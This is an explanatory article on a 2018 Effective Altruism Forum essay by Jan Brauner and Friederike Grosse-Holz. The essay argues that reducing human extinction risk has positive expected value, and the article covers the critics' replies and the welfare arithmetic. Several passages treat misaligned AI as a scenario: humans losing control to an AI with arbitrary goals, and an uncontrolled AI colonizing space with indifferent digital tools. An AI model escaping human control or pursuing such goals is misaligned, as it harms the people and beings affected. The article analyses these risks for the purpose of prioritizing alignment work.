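# "The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive": the 2018 essay by Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz

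## The question the essay asks and the assumptions it makes

*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* is an essay by Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz on whether preventing human extinction would make the long-term future better or worse. It appeared on December 9, 2018 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many people in the movement treat preventing extinction as a top priority, which usually assumes that a future with humanity is better than one without. Brauner and Grosse-Holz try to check that assumption, and conclude that efforts to prevent extinction are good in expectation on most of the moral views they consider.

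The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement, funded the work, though the authors present the views as their own. Brauner conceived the arguments, and both authors structured and wrote the text. Brauner, a researcher from the University of Oxford and the think tank RAND, later became the first staff member of the AI safety unit in the European Union's AI Office, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Grosse-Holz has a background in biology, worked at the UK AI Security Institute, and then joined the same EU office as Lead of AI Safety, according to the CPDP conference's speaker page, *Friederike Grosse-Holz*.

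The essay has three main published replies. Anthony DiGiovanni disputes both its ethical premises and its predictions about future civilizations. Pilz, Bergman and colleagues replied in a post under the name "Red Team 8", and Jacy Reese Anthis wrote an essay on the expected value of human expansion.

### Why the answer is not obvious

If humanity survives the next few centuries and spreads to a thousand planets where nearly everyone lives in inescapable misery, whoever prevented extinction will have helped make that misery possible. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention this danger and a second one, that humane values might have little influence over the future, so that powerful agents do great harm to other beings. If such outcomes are likely enough or bad enough, preventing extinction does more harm than good, and altruists should prioritize other ways to improve the future.

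Nobody knows which future would follow survival, so Brauner and Grosse-Holz work with expected value (EV), which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A future that will probably be good can still have a negative expected value. Suppose there is a three in four chance of a future worth +10 and a one in four chance of a future worth −50. The first contributes 7.5 and the second −12.5, for a total of −5. A future that will probably be bad can likewise have a positive expected value. This matters for the essay because Brauner and Grosse-Holz never claim that most futures are good. They think that the good ones contain more value than the bad ones contain disvalue.

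Brauner and Grosse-Holz use "extinction risk reduction" to mean efforts that lower the probability that humanity dies out. They include all the side effects of these efforts when judging their expected value. For instance, a programme to monitor new diseases might stop a pandemic that would kill everyone, but it would also stop smaller pandemics and might make governments trust one another more.

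### Two assumptions that hold throughout

The first assumption is that what happens in the billions of years to come matters morally. Brauner and Grosse-Holz do not defend it. In a comment on the forum post, David Manheim objected that the essay did not engage with discount rates or the choice between short-term and long-term priorities, and asked them to make their implicit assumptions clearer. A discount rate is the percentage by which a benefit counts for less with each year of delay. Because the discount compounds, even a small rate has a large effect over long periods. *The discount rate is not zero* gives the example of a million people alive 1,500 years from now, whose combined welfare, discounted at 1% a year, counts for less than a third of one living person's. A reader who discounts future welfare at a similar rate can disregard the essay, since almost everything in it concerns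 people much further away than 1,500 years.

Brauner replied that the essay takes concern for the long term as a premise and works out what follows for someone who does not strongly discount future lives, and pointed to the passage where the authors state this premise. That answers the complaint about clarity. Manheim accepted the limited scope but added that, without any discounting, it seems nearly always better to save resources than to spend them now, and that discounting costs but not benefits looks incoherent. Brauner did not respond to this in the thread. The essay contains part of an answer, because the authors argue near the end that extinction risks are urgent. Money saved for the year 2500 cannot prevent an extinction in 2050, which is a reason to act early even without valuing later people less. This does not determine how much to spend now and how much to save.

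Brauner and Grosse-Holz's second assumption is that we should aim to satisfy our reflected preferences, meaning the moral preferences we would hold after an idealized process of reflection. They let the reader choose the process. It could involve becoming far more intelligent and spending millions of years in philosophical discussion, or keeping roughly the moral intuitions one has now and only learning more facts, such as what consciousness is and which creatures have it.

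This standard lets people with quite different moral views follow the same argument, and it turns part of the problem into asking whether the people or machines who shape the future would want what we would want on reflection. The drawback is that nobody has gone through this process of reflection, so any claim that an outcome is good is partly a guess about what the reader would come to think. Two readers who agree on every fact about the future could still reach opposite conclusions if reflection would lead them to different values. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept this, which is why they say their conclusion holds from "many" or "most" views, not all.

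### The narrower moral assumptions

Most of the arguments also assume consequentialism, the view that actions are right or wrong because of the state of the world they bring about. On this view, following a rule, such as a rule against lying, does not matter in itself.

Parts 1.1 and 1.2 of the essay, which estimate how good a future with humanity would be, add two further commitments. The first is welfarism, the view that what matters about a state of the world is how well the lives of its sentient beings go. Brauner and Grosse-Holz understand welfare broadly, to include pleasure and pain, the satisfaction of preferences, and more complex values. The second is the total view in population ethics, the branch of ethics about how to value outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's welfare, wherever and whenever they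 live, so a new being with a good life makes the world better by existing. In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Lewis (2018) gives the example that creating someone who will live fifty happy years is just as good, on this view, as giving an existing person fifty more happy years. Many people reject the total view. Some hold that an act can be good only if it is good for somebody who exists anyway, so they do not think the loss of future happy lives is a large part of what makes extinction bad.

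Only parts of the essay depend on these narrower commitments. Brauner and Grosse-Holz describe welfarism as, in a way, a guess about how our reflected preferences would turn out. The first argument in part 1.2 is about whether future agents will share our reflected preferences, and it needs no particular moral theory. Welfarism enters only with the later question of how well future beings will fare. The authors also note that part 2.2, on improving things that already exist elsewhere in the universe, depends on neither welfarism nor consequentialism. So a reader who finds the total view absurd would have to reject a good deal of part 1, but could still use much of the rest.

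Adding up welfare requires first deciding how much suffering counts relative to happiness. Suppose a world contains 1,000 happy lives worth +1 each and 10 wretched lives worth −20 each. On the symmetric total view, which weighs happiness and suffering equally, the total is 1,000 − 200 = +800. If suffering counts ten times as heavily, the total is 1,000 − 2,000 = −1,000. This second weighting is a mild example of what Brauner and Grosse-Holz call a disvalue-focused view, one that makes preventing bad things much more important than creating good ones. On the strongest versions, happy lives add almost nothing, so a growing population is bad if it increases total suffering, even if its ratio of happiness to suffering is far better than today's. Brauner and Grosse-Holz intend their framework to cover both symmetric and disvalue-focused views, and they say the degree of disvalue focus is a chief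 influence on the answer. Whether equal weighting is defensible at all is one of the main disputes about the essay.

### Why space settlement stands in for the whole future

The authors treat "a future with humanity" as if it meant "(post-)human space colonization". The part of the universe that a civilization could settle seems enormous, so a future with space settlement would probably contain vastly more beings than one confined to Earth. Settlement does not seem too unlikely if humanity survives, and even a low probability would put most of the expected beings in that scenario. Suppose, for illustration, that a surviving humanity has only a 1% chance of settling space, but a settled universe would hold a million times as many beings as an Earth-bound future. The expected number of beings in space is then 10,000 for every one on Earth, and more than 99.9% of all expected beings live in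 the settlement scenario. For anyone who adds up welfare, the value of the future is very nearly the value of that scenario.

The calculation relies on the total view and on not discounting the future, and it would fail if settling space were nearly impossible. Brauner and Grosse-Holz grant in a footnote that some considerations might make them less certain on this point.

Their term covers every settlement of space that originates from human civilization, including cases in which neither biological humans nor human values play any role. This could happen if humans lost control of a superintelligent AI that then spread through space. In the essay, an uncontrolled AI can therefore be both a cause of extinction and a source of human-derived settlement.

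In Appendix 1, Brauner and Grosse-Holz discuss futures in which humanity never leaves Earth. They consider this case of very limited relevance because so few of the expected beings live in such futures and because they think, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that a civilization which avoids extinction may well reach a post-human stage by default. They still judge that most welfarist views would favour preventing extinction in this case too.

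This is straightforward for someone who thinks humans matter much more than animals, unless that person also holds a suffering-focused view such as antinatalism, which opposes bringing new people into existence. For someone who gives animals serious weight, it depends mostly on wild animals, because they vastly outnumber farmed animals and factory farming may not last. Humanity's largest effect on wild animals so far has been to permanently reduce their numbers by destroying habitat, and the authors expect this to continue as the human population grows. People also kill many wild animals directly, but nobody knows whether those deaths are more painful than the deaths the animals would otherwise have met. Because wild animals have such short generations, people prevent far more of them from existing than they kill.

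Whether all this counts for or against human survival depends on whether a typical wild animal's life contains more suffering than happiness. If it does, habitat loss is an improvement because it leaves fewer wild animals; otherwise it is a harm. A conservationist will object to it either way. The authors add that humans with better knowledge and tools might one day improve wild animals' lives, as some vaccinations already do, and that this might offset part of the harm. The appendix is therefore less decisive than its opening judgement suggests, since a welfarist who cares about animals and thinks that most wild lives are good could reasonably reach the opposite judgement. The same belief about wild animals can also count for human survival in one setting and against it in the other, because humans on Earth reduce the number of wild animals, while humans who carried ecosystems to other planets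 would increase it.

### The argument as one sum

With these pieces in place, the whole essay fits into one line:

EV of an effort = d × (C − E) + S

Here d is the amount by which the effort lowers the probability of extinction, C is the expected value of (post-)human space colonization, E is the expected value of whatever happens if humanity dies out, and S is the expected value of the effort's side effects. Brauner and Grosse-Holz write out only the difference C − E, in a footnote, and call this simplification "very uncharitable" to extinction risk reduction because of the considerations that parts 2 and 3 add. Omitting d doesn't affect whether C − E is positive or negative. But the size of d matters once side effects are included, because any single effort changes the probability of extinction only slightly, so a moderate side effect can outweigh the main effect.

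As an invented example, suppose a person expects space colonization to be bad, with C at −20, and an effort lowers the probability of extinction by one in a thousand. If the universe stays empty after extinction, E is 0 and the main effect is −0.02, so the effort looks harmful. But if extinction would lead to something worse than space colonization by humans, with E at −50, the main effect is +0.03. If E is 0 but the effort also has side effects worth +0.03, the total is +0.01. A person who is pessimistic about humanity's future can therefore have two separate reasons to want humanity to survive.

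Part 1 estimates C, provisionally assuming that E is zero. The authors first extrapolate from the humans, farmed animals and wild animals alive today (1.1), then consider what tools and preferences future agents will have (1.2). Part 1.3 covers option value, the value of letting later and wiser agents decide not to colonize space. The authors note that a perfect estimate of C would already include this value, but they discuss it separately because it is easy to overlook.

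Part 2 drops the assumption of an empty universe. Extraterrestrials or the descendants of a surviving animal species might colonize space in humanity's place, which changes E (2.1). The universe might also already contain suffering, or something else that we would care about on reflection (2.2). Of that suffering, only the part that survivors could relieve or might make worse affects the result, because the rest appears in both C and E and cancels out.

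Part 3 is about S. It covers whether efforts against extinction also prevent lesser catastrophes that would set civilization on a worse course (3.1) and whether they promote coordination, peace and stability (3.2). The authors ask readers not to take the conclusion of any one part out of context, because a reader who stopped after part 1.1 would think the sign of the whole sum is unclear, and one who stopped after part 1.2 would think it is probably positive.

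## Would a future shaped by humanity's descendants be good?

In part 1.1, Brauner and Grosse-Holz imagine humanity much as it is now, spreading to other planets with its farms and wildlife. The value of such a future depends on how many beings of each kind would exist and how well they would live.

### Extrapolating from the beings alive today

For each human there are three or four farmed land animals, about 13 farmed fish, about 10,000 wild vertebrates, and between 100 million and 10 billion wild insects and spiders. There are also about 10 wild birds for each farmed bird and 100 wild mammals for each farmed mammal. Brauner and Grosse-Holz take these estimates from Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering. They expect the number of animals per human to fall, because wild populations have been shrinking and because moral concern or cheaper substitutes may end animal farming. They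 are less sure that the number of farmed animals per human will fall, because meat consumption per person has risen for more than fifty years.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz judge the average human life to be good. Most people report being happy, and a study that sampled Americans' moods during the day found an average happiness of 65 out of 100. Suicide accounts for only 1.7% of US deaths. They admit that people may stay alive for their children's sake or from fear of hell, and that a person can value a life that contains more suffering than happiness. DiGiovanni adds that the Gallup World Poll, a major source of life-satisfaction figures, leaves out people in institutions such as prisons, who are probably less happy than average.

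About 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the average life there is bad, though experts disagree about some species. Wild animals' lives are harder to judge. Most wild animals belong to small species that produce huge numbers of young, nearly all of which die early and often painfully. They think that total welfare is negative on most welfarist views, and more so the more moral weight these small animals are given.

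The sum therefore depends on how much a beetle's experience counts relative to a human's. One option is to weight each being by how conscious it is, using its number of neurons as a rough proxy. In the essay's mathematical model, space colonization has a positive expected value if beings count in proportion to their number of neurons, because happy humans dominate the total. The expected value is negative if beings count in proportion to the square root of that number, because suffering wild animals then dominate.

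Weighting by the square root of neuron count, rather than by the count itself, makes a large difference for insects. An ant has about 250,000 neurons and a human about 86 billion. The ant figure is typical of small insects. Raji and Potter (2021), in *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains*, counted about 199,000 in a fruit fly's brain and 218,000 to 226,000 in three mosquito species. Weighted by neuron count, an ant counts for about 1/344,000 of a human. The square roots are 500 and about 293,000, so weighting by them makes the ant count for about 1/587 of a human, nearly 600 times as much.

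Even with the lower weight, the total could be negative. With 100 million such insects per human, the low end of today's range, the insects' combined moral weight would be about 290 times that of the humans. If their lives were as bad as human lives are good, the total would be heavily negative. A positive total therefore requires far fewer insects per human in settled space, better insect lives, or a further discount on insects. Changing the inputs could reverse the sign again, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz say in a footnote that they have low confidence in their estimates of the moral weight of insects, the future number of insects per human, the welfare of both, and the chance that humanity will eventually improve wild animals' lives.

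DiGiovanni points out that even a tiny chance of spreading wildlife matters at this scale. A one-in-a-million chance of filling a million Earth-sized planets with wild animals, or simulations of them, adds one Earth's worth of wild animals in expectation.

The extrapolation also leaves out digital minds, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz concede that this may be too simple for a species able to cross interstellar space. They are extrapolating from 200 years of industrial history to hundreds of millions of years, and they suspect that anyone who had tried this in the past would have got it wrong. DiGiovanni gives the example of someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to prevent a large rise in human-caused suffering, and who would have failed to foresee factory farming.

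### What future agents would want

In part 1.2, Brauner and Grosse-Holz start from the claim that future agents will have powerful tools. Technology makes it easier to act on preferences of every kind. Someone who finds an injured stranger can call an ambulance instead of carrying them home, and someone who wants cheap meat can buy it from a factory farm. With much stronger tools, the state of the world would increasingly depend on what the agents in control want. They also expect future agents to have better ways of reaching compromises, which would weaken the objection that economic and political systems already produce outcomes few individuals want.

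The next premise is that many of these agents' preferences will be other-regarding, meaning they concern the world apart from any effect on the agent. A soldier who wants enemies dead so he can take their land has a self-regarding preference, while one who hates them and would want them to suffer even if nobody gained by it has an other-regarding preference. Other-regarding preferences matter because powerless beings depend on what powerful agents care about.

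Evolution might eliminate altruistic values. Altruism probably spread among early humans because helping others in a small tribe of relatives often helped one's own genes, and nobody could work out when it did. An agent that can work this out will help others only when it benefits from doing so, and may outcompete sincere altruists. Brauner and Grosse-Holz respond in Appendix 2 with an argument from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, that selection among far-sighted agents favours patience over selfishness. An altruist who plans far ahead will also gather resources and resist being pushed aside, since doing good later requires power. The researcher Carl Shulman adds that altruists settling space would be only slightly disadvantaged against agents that care only about expansion. A civilization could also coordinate to stop the selection, for instance under a single world authority.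 Tomasik finds Christiano's argument valid but doubts that very patient altruists would outcompete corporations and governments with medium-term goals, given how little control humane values have today.

Patient agents are not necessarily kind. DiGiovanni notes that a sadist could also care about the very long term, as could a dictator who expected to live for thousands of years, though he grants that people who care about the distant future today tend to be altruistic. Appendix 2 therefore gives some reason to expect preferences that extend beyond the agent's own life, but much less reason to expect those preferences to be good.

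Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare future agents' other-regarding preferences with our reflected preferences. The two are parallel if future agents want what we would want on reflection, orthogonal if they value things we are neutral about, and anti-parallel if they value exactly what we would find bad. Future agents who care about moral reflection will have more time, intelligence and knowledge for it than we do, perhaps including direct experience of what other beings feel. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect these agents' preferences to end up closer to parallel than to anti-parallel, though they can't say how close.

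Future agents may also not reflect at all. Humans could lose control to an AI with some arbitrary goal, or human values could drift, especially among digital minds without a human brain's structure. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that the resulting preferences would almost certainly be orthogonal to ours, because very few of the many possible preferences are the exact opposite of ours. Their example is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It has no particular aversion to flourishing life, just as we have no particular aversion to paperclips.

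This argument works well for an AI with an arbitrary goal but less well for people, whose preferences are not random. People care a great deal about one another's welfare, and sometimes that takes the form of hatred or revenge. A mind that resembles ours is more likely than an arbitrary mind to share our values, but also more likely to hold the opposite ones.

In Appendix 3, Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that most people would prefer others to be happy if it required no sacrifice, and that few have a general wish for suffering. Societies forbid hurting (some) others but don't forbid helping them. If 5% of a society wanted to torment some group of powerless beings and 95% objected, the law would probably keep the share of tormentors below 5%. Cruelty has also declined over history, and people now cause suffering mostly through indifference or laziness. Brauner and Grosse-Holz admit that the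 balance is hard to quantify. The evidence from law is also weakest for the beings that matter most here, since laws have protected animals far less than people.

Agents that don't enjoy cruelty might still find it useful. Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, gives the example of an agent that threatens to torture many simulated copies of a rival unless the rival hands over resources in space. Such a threat works only if the rival cares about the copies, so carrying it out would produce what the rival finds worst. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also mention this kind of blackmail, but expect agents to devote few resources to it because uncooperative behaviour is bad for everyone. Anthis acknowledges that threats may rarely need to be carried out, and that agents might prevent them by committing in advance not to give in.

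### From preferences to welfare

This part of the argument relies on welfarism. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider the welfare of powerful agents and powerless beings separately. They expect powerful agents to live well, because these agents will use their tools for their own benefit and will usually gain by cooperating. A civilization that has survived long enough to settle space is probably good at coordination. DiGiovanni is less confident, because game theory has several explanations for how rational agents can fail to cooperate even when all of them would gain.

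Powerless beings could far outnumber powerful ones. Many would be sentient tools, beings that can feel and that others create for their usefulness. Examples are farmed animals, insects released to make a planet habitable, robots with feelings, and simulated minds used for experiments or entertainment. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that if the creators are indifferent to these beings, the effects on the beings' welfare are random and average zero.

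Brauner and Grosse-Holz make an exception for animals shaped by evolution, whose default welfare may be negative. One fatal injury reduces an animal's number of descendants more than any single pleasure can increase it, so evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure. Animals also tire of pleasures, which stops them from, say, eating forever, but there is less need for pain to fade in this way. Designers of digital minds would not have to copy these features.

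Agents who care about welfare for its own sake could go further and build minds for extreme happiness, while cruel agents could build minds for extreme suffering. Either kind of mind would probably produce far more feeling per unit of resources than a sentient tool built only to do a job. For comparison, a human body uses about 20% of its energy on the brain, only a fraction of that on conscious experience, and a smaller fraction still on very intense experience. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore think these two kinds of mind would mainly determine the future's value. They expect many more agents to favour happiness than suffering, so they expect far more resources to go to happy minds and the total value to be positive.

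The expected value of the future can be positive even if good futures are unlikely. In the essay's "rather good" futures, agents share our reflected preferences and spend heavily on what we would value. In its "rather bad" futures, agents are selfish or pursue things we don't care about, so they spend very little on producing anything we would find terrible. The sign of the expected value depends on how close to zero the value of these rather bad futures is. Suppose that 10% of futures are worth +100 and 90% are worth −5. The expected value is 10 − 4.5 = +5.5. If the bad futures are worth −12 instead, it is 10 − 10.8 = −0.8.

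It also depends on good futures being as good as +100, which they are mainly because their agents create happy minds. A reader later asked Brauner what would follow, judged by total welfare, if future people were mostly deontologists, who judge acts by duties and rules, or saw no reason to create happy beings. Brauner replied, two years after writing the essay and without rereading it, that none of its arguments requires future agents to create many beings with high welfare. That is true of the general argument about parallel preferences, but the welfare argument in part 1.2 relies on such beings for most of its value. Without them, a good future's value would come only from the lives of the agents and their tools, and its advantage over bad futures could be small.

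### Harm without malice

Factory farming is the obvious reason to doubt that the effects of indifference average out to zero. Chickens suffer because people want cheap meat, though hardly anyone involved wants them to suffer. Brauner and Grosse-Holz use this example, along with slave labour and wars over resources, to show that side effects can do more harm than the intended effects do good.

In the forum comments, Michael St. Jules says he expects indifference to do harm on average, because breeding and confining chickens for productivity causes them chronic pain, disease and cannibalism, and their wild relatives probably live better. He thinks the same could happen to digital minds. Their makers might design them for one set of conditions and then use them in harsher ones, with no incentive to readjust what the minds feel. If developers find such minds through expensive automated search,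 they will also tend to reuse them for tasks far from the original one.

Brauner replied that the tool's life should be compared with the tool never existing. He argued that a mind working in worse conditions than its designers intended might still have a good life overall. He and Grosse-Holz had assumed that the average value of such lives is zero because nobody knows how future agents will make and use these tools. St. Jules answered that it would be just as reasonable to assume zero for the conditions the designers intended, and harsher use would then make the average negative. Brauner called these "very good points" and conceded that this part of the essay is speculative and that one could easily reach a different conclusion. He maintained that the result depends more on whether future agents' preferences agree with ours.

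St. Jules seems right that ignorance does not favour zero over other averages. Brauner and Grosse-Holz themselves estimate that the average is negative in the largest present case of beings kept as tools. Their second defence is that makers could probably avoid most of a tool's suffering while keeping most of its productivity, so even a little concern could prevent much of the suffering. Farmed animals give reason to doubt this. Most people around the world say they care about farm animals' welfare, though indirect questioning suggests they care less than they say, and factory farms are still the norm.

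The future could still be good overall even if it contained many unhappy tools. Suppose future agents spend half their resources on tools with an average welfare of −1 per unit of resources, and 0.5% on minds made for happiness. The happy minds balance the tools if they yield +100 per unit. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that minds designed for experience could be more efficient by orders of magnitude, so +100 is within the range they have in mind. But agents would have to choose to spend the 0.5%, and nobody has built such a mind or measured its efficiency.

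### Whether value is harder to produce than suffering

DiGiovanni's objection concerns how efficiently good things can be produced. Many people who care about the long-term future hold that value is complex, meaning that a world is very good only if it combines many things, perhaps friendship and knowledge as well as pleasure. A world that lacks some of them loses most of its value. Suffering can make a world very bad without any such combination. DiGiovanni quotes a comparison by the philosopher Thomas Hurka, in which a world containing only intense, mindless pleasure seems "surely not very good", while a world containing only intense pain seems vastly worse than nothing.

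Someone who shares these judgements should expect most imperfect futures to contain little value and much suffering. In the example with 10% good futures, this makes the +100 rarer or harder to reach and lowers the −5. Minds kept in constant bliss wouldn't add much value either. DiGiovanni observes that many who think value is complex would refuse to enter the experience machine, the philosopher Robert Nozick's imagined device for supplying any experience one likes.

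The objection is much weaker for a hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter, because a blissful mind need not be more complex than an agonized one. DiGiovanni concedes that it also weakens if simple pleasures can cancel out simple pains, and that the expected value could still be positive if the rare ideal futures contain enough value. But the objection exposes a tension in part 1.2. Brauner and Grosse-Holz define welfare broadly enough to include complex values, but their case for happy minds that need few resources is most convincing if welfare is simple.

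### The will argument among other arguments

Anthis calls this the "Value Through Intent" or "will" argument: humans gain more control over the universe as technology improves, and they tend to want good more than bad. He told Brauner that the argument is viable but other considerations outweigh it. His essay sets out six arguments that human expansion has positive expected value, six that it has negative expected value, and eleven that could count either way. He counters the will argument by pointing to the many human aims that lead people to harm others, such as power, status and novelty. In space, these aims might lead to war games with sentient participants or a labour force that cannot leave. Factory farming is consistent with both views, since people don't aim at the suffering but could end it and choose not to.

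Anthis also scored the arguments by how much weight he gives them and combined the scores in several ways. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40% and weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. These figures show how one person's judgements add up under different methods, not the probability that the future will be bad. He also warns that several of the arguments overlap, so a careless user could count the same evidence twice.

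Anthis concludes that the expected value is "not highly positive", which allows for it being slightly positive. Brauner and Grosse-Holz find a positive value only on the "majority, but not overwhelming majority" of welfarist views, and a negative one on views that focus relatively strongly on disvalue. Brauner wrote to Anthis that he doesn't think the argument from future agents' preferences is very strong on its own. He said he relies more on what humanity's survivors might do about suffering that already exists, the lasting damage from lesser catastrophes, and who else might settle space.

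## What happens without humanity, and what else prevention efforts change

Brauner relies more on three arguments from parts 2 and 3 of the essay than on the will argument. He ranked the relief of existing suffering (part 2.2) first, the long-term damage from lesser catastrophes (part 3) second, and the danger that other civilizations would be worse than ours (part 2.1) third. Anthis worried that the essay neglected arguments like these, since many people in effective altruism justify a heavy focus on extinction with the will argument alone. Brauner pointed out that each of the three has its own part of the essay, with a rough numerical estimate. The estimates are products of guesses, and modest changes to those guesses can reverse the results.

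### Who else might settle space

In Part 1, Brauner and Grosse-Holz value extinction at zero because they assume that the universe would stay empty. But most disasters that could kill every human would leave other animals alive. The exceptions they make are some cosmic catastrophes, some forms of nanotechnology, and misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend). Surviving animals would have hundreds of millions of years to evolve into a technological species. Extraterrestrials might also settle the region of space that humanity would have settled.

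Brauner and Grosse-Holz say they can only guess whether such civilizations would be kinder than ours. They argue that our reflected preferences probably depend in part on human culture and the structure of the human brain, so our descendants are more likely than another species to share them. Several readers of a draft disagreed because they expected their own reflected preferences not to depend on anything specifically human.

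A footnote turns this into a formula. Let V be the value that (post-)human colonization would create and D the disvalue, so that C = V − D. Let V′ and D′ be the same quantities for a civilization that replaces humanity. Three guesses connect them:

- p is the probability that someone else settles space if humanity dies out.
- r compares the two civilizations' ratios of value to disvalue: V′/D′ = r × V/D. The authors assume that r lies between 0 and 1, because others would care less about what we care about.
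- a compares the total amounts: V′ + D′ = a × (V + D). It also lies between 0 and 1, because beings with alien preferences would often produce things that we are neutral about.

The expected value of extinction is then E = p × (V′ − D′). If we write k for r × V/D, then V′ = k × D′, and the total gives D′ = a × (V + D)/(k + 1). Substituting both yields

E = p × a × (V + D) × (k − 1)/(k + 1)

The sign of E depends only on whether k is above or below 1. A future pessimist thinks V is smaller than D, so k is below 1 and extinction has negative value. For a future optimist, k can be above or below 1.

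The table uses p = 0.3, which DiGiovanni reports as the authors' own guess, and the illustrative values r = 0.5, a = 0.5 and V + D = 100.

| | V | D | C | E | C − E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong pessimist | 20 | 80 | −60 | −11.7 | −48.3 |
| Mild pessimist | 49 | 51 | −2 | −5.3 | +3.3 |
| Mild optimist | 60 | 40 | +20 | −2.1 | +22.1 |
| Strong optimist | 80 | 20 | +60 | +5.0 | +55.0 |

For the strong pessimist, k is 0.5 × 20/80 = 0.125. The replacement civilization creates 50 units in total, about 5.6 of value and 44.4 of disvalue. Its net value is −38.9, and multiplying by 0.3 gives −11.7.

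Only the mild pessimist's result changes sign. With these values, anyone who puts V below about 47 still concludes that preventing extinction is harmful. Even if the replacement civilization created as much as humanity (a = 1) and all of it was disvalue (r = 0), the strong pessimist's result would be −30. That result could become positive only if the probability of replacement exceeded 60%.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz make a weaker claim, which the table supports. They say pessimists should update more than optimists, so a person torn equally between the two positions should come to view preventing extinction more favorably. Someone who gives the strong pessimist and the strong optimist equal credence starts at 0 and ends at about +3.3. This shift depends on r being below 1. If r is 1, E is p × a × C, so every verdict shrinks by 15% but keeps its sign, and the undecided person stays at 0.

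DiGiovanni gives a simpler condition for pessimists. If colonization by others is x times as bad as colonization by humans and happens with probability p, preventing extinction is good only if x is greater than 1/p. At p = 0.3, colonization by others must be more than 3.3 times as bad. The mild pessimist in the table meets this condition, because −17.5 is almost nine times as bad as −2, but the strong pessimist does not, because −38.9 is less bad than −60.

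DiGiovanni adds that the threshold is higher. A new species on Earth would probably need millions of years to reach our technology, and extraterrestrials might need billions, so either could settle less of the universe than humanity. Brauner and Grosse-Holz allow for late arrival by lowering p. There is also very little evidence about x, since we know of only one species that might settle space. Humans have extended moral concern to strangers and partly to animals, but they have also committed genocides, built factory farms and shown more planned aggression than other primates. DiGiovanni concludes that the evidence does not support the condition, and notes that Brauner and Grosse-Holz never say it does.

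Later work puts the chance of replacement much higher. *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* estimates the share that other civilizations would take of the resources humanity would have used if it had colonized space. Its best guess is 84%, and its conservative estimate is 64%. Both estimates assume a form of evidential decision theory, which values a choice partly for what it indicates about the choices of similar agents elsewhere, including exact copies of us in distant parts of the universe. Up to a point, the more common civilizations are, the more copies of us there should be, so worlds with many civilizations get more weight. Under causal decision theory, which counts only what an act causes, the claim that others would take most of the resources is mostly wrong. Both estimates exclude any species that might later evolve on Earth, which has an estimated one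 to two billion habitable years left.

A companion post, *The Convergent Path to the Stars*, challenges the assumption that r is well below 1. It starts from a principle of mediocrity, which says we should expect humanity's descendants and other civilizations to produce similar value unless we have information that distinguishes them. We would need to find that humanity is strongly abnormal before moving far from this expectation.

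If both posts are right, p is about 0.84 while r and a are near 1. The strong optimist's +60 then falls to about +10, and the strong pessimist's −60 rises to about −10. Extinction would matter much less to both of them, though neither would change sides. However, humanity could be a typical species and still be the one most likely to produce descendants who share human values. The mediocrity argument is most convincing to readers who, like those who commented on the draft, expect that reflection would make their values independent of their human origins.

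### Uncontrolled AI as both descendant and replacement

An AI that kills humanity and settles space counts as (post-)human colonization in part 1 but as an alternative to it in part 2.1. Whether this event belongs to C or to E depends on the risk that a prevention effort addresses.

In a hypothetical example, an optimist values a future under human control at +40 and one under uncontrolled AI at −10, and humanity has a 30% chance of losing control to AI if it survives other dangers. For work against pandemics, AI takeover is one possible result of survival, so it belongs in C, which is 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 10 = +25. For work against AI takeover, the AI future is the result of failure, so it belongs in E, and success is worth 40 − (−10) = +50.

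A pessimist might value the two futures at −10 and −30. If the universe would otherwise stay empty, surviving a pandemic is then worth 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × (−30) = −16. Preventing an AI takeover is worth −10 − (−30) = +20. This person could consistently oppose efforts to stop pandemics and support efforts to control AI. Brauner and Grosse-Holz draw a similar distinction because they expect misaligned AI to colonize space, perhaps creating many digital minds as tools regardless of how those minds feel. They think colonization guided by human values would be better according to nearly all moral views, which gives pessimists in particular a reason to work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

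DiGiovanni is less sure. He finds it plausible, though "very tentatively so", that uncontrolled AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans would. If the pessimist above valued the AI future at −8, preventing it would be worth −2. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's reasoning allows for this, because they say that colonization by agents with alien values might often look close to neutral to us. Whether a pessimist should favor work to prevent uncontrolled AI therefore depends on whether an indifferent AI would cause more suffering as a side effect than people with mixed motives would.

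AI also affects the comparison with other species. *Questioning the Value of Extinction Risk Reduction*, the "Red Team 8" reply by Pilz and colleagues, suggests that humanity may be more likely than the average species to create misaligned AI. If so, extraterrestrials or a later species on Earth might make better use of space than we would, and r could be above 1. The same section still concludes that human survival is probably positive, because agents who deliberately create value are more likely than agents who deliberately create disvalue. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention a version of this worry, in which intelligent ants coordinate better than humans and avoid creating misaligned AI. They set it aside because it requires very specific judgements that are unlikely to be robust. That is fair, but their assumption that r is at most 1 is also a judgement about civilizations that nobody has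 observed.

### Suffering that humanity's descendants could relieve

The argument Brauner ranks highest is that, with more knowledge and reflection, we might discover that the universe is already full of beings or things that matter morally. These exist whether or not humanity survives, but our descendants could improve what exists as well as add to it.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz give some deliberately strange examples. Consciousness might be present in fundamental physics. We might live in a computer simulation but be able to influence the world outside it, where most of what matters is. Agents too far apart to communicate might still cooperate by reasoning about what each other would do. The authors put little weight on any one example and think that most of the expected value comes from possibilities nobody has thought of. Their main evidence is that people have repeatedly come to care about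 more things, including ecosystems, the suffering of wild animals and the welfare of distant generations.

This matters most to someone with a disvalue-focused view, who would weigh the possible benefit of relieving existing suffering against the new suffering that colonization would create.

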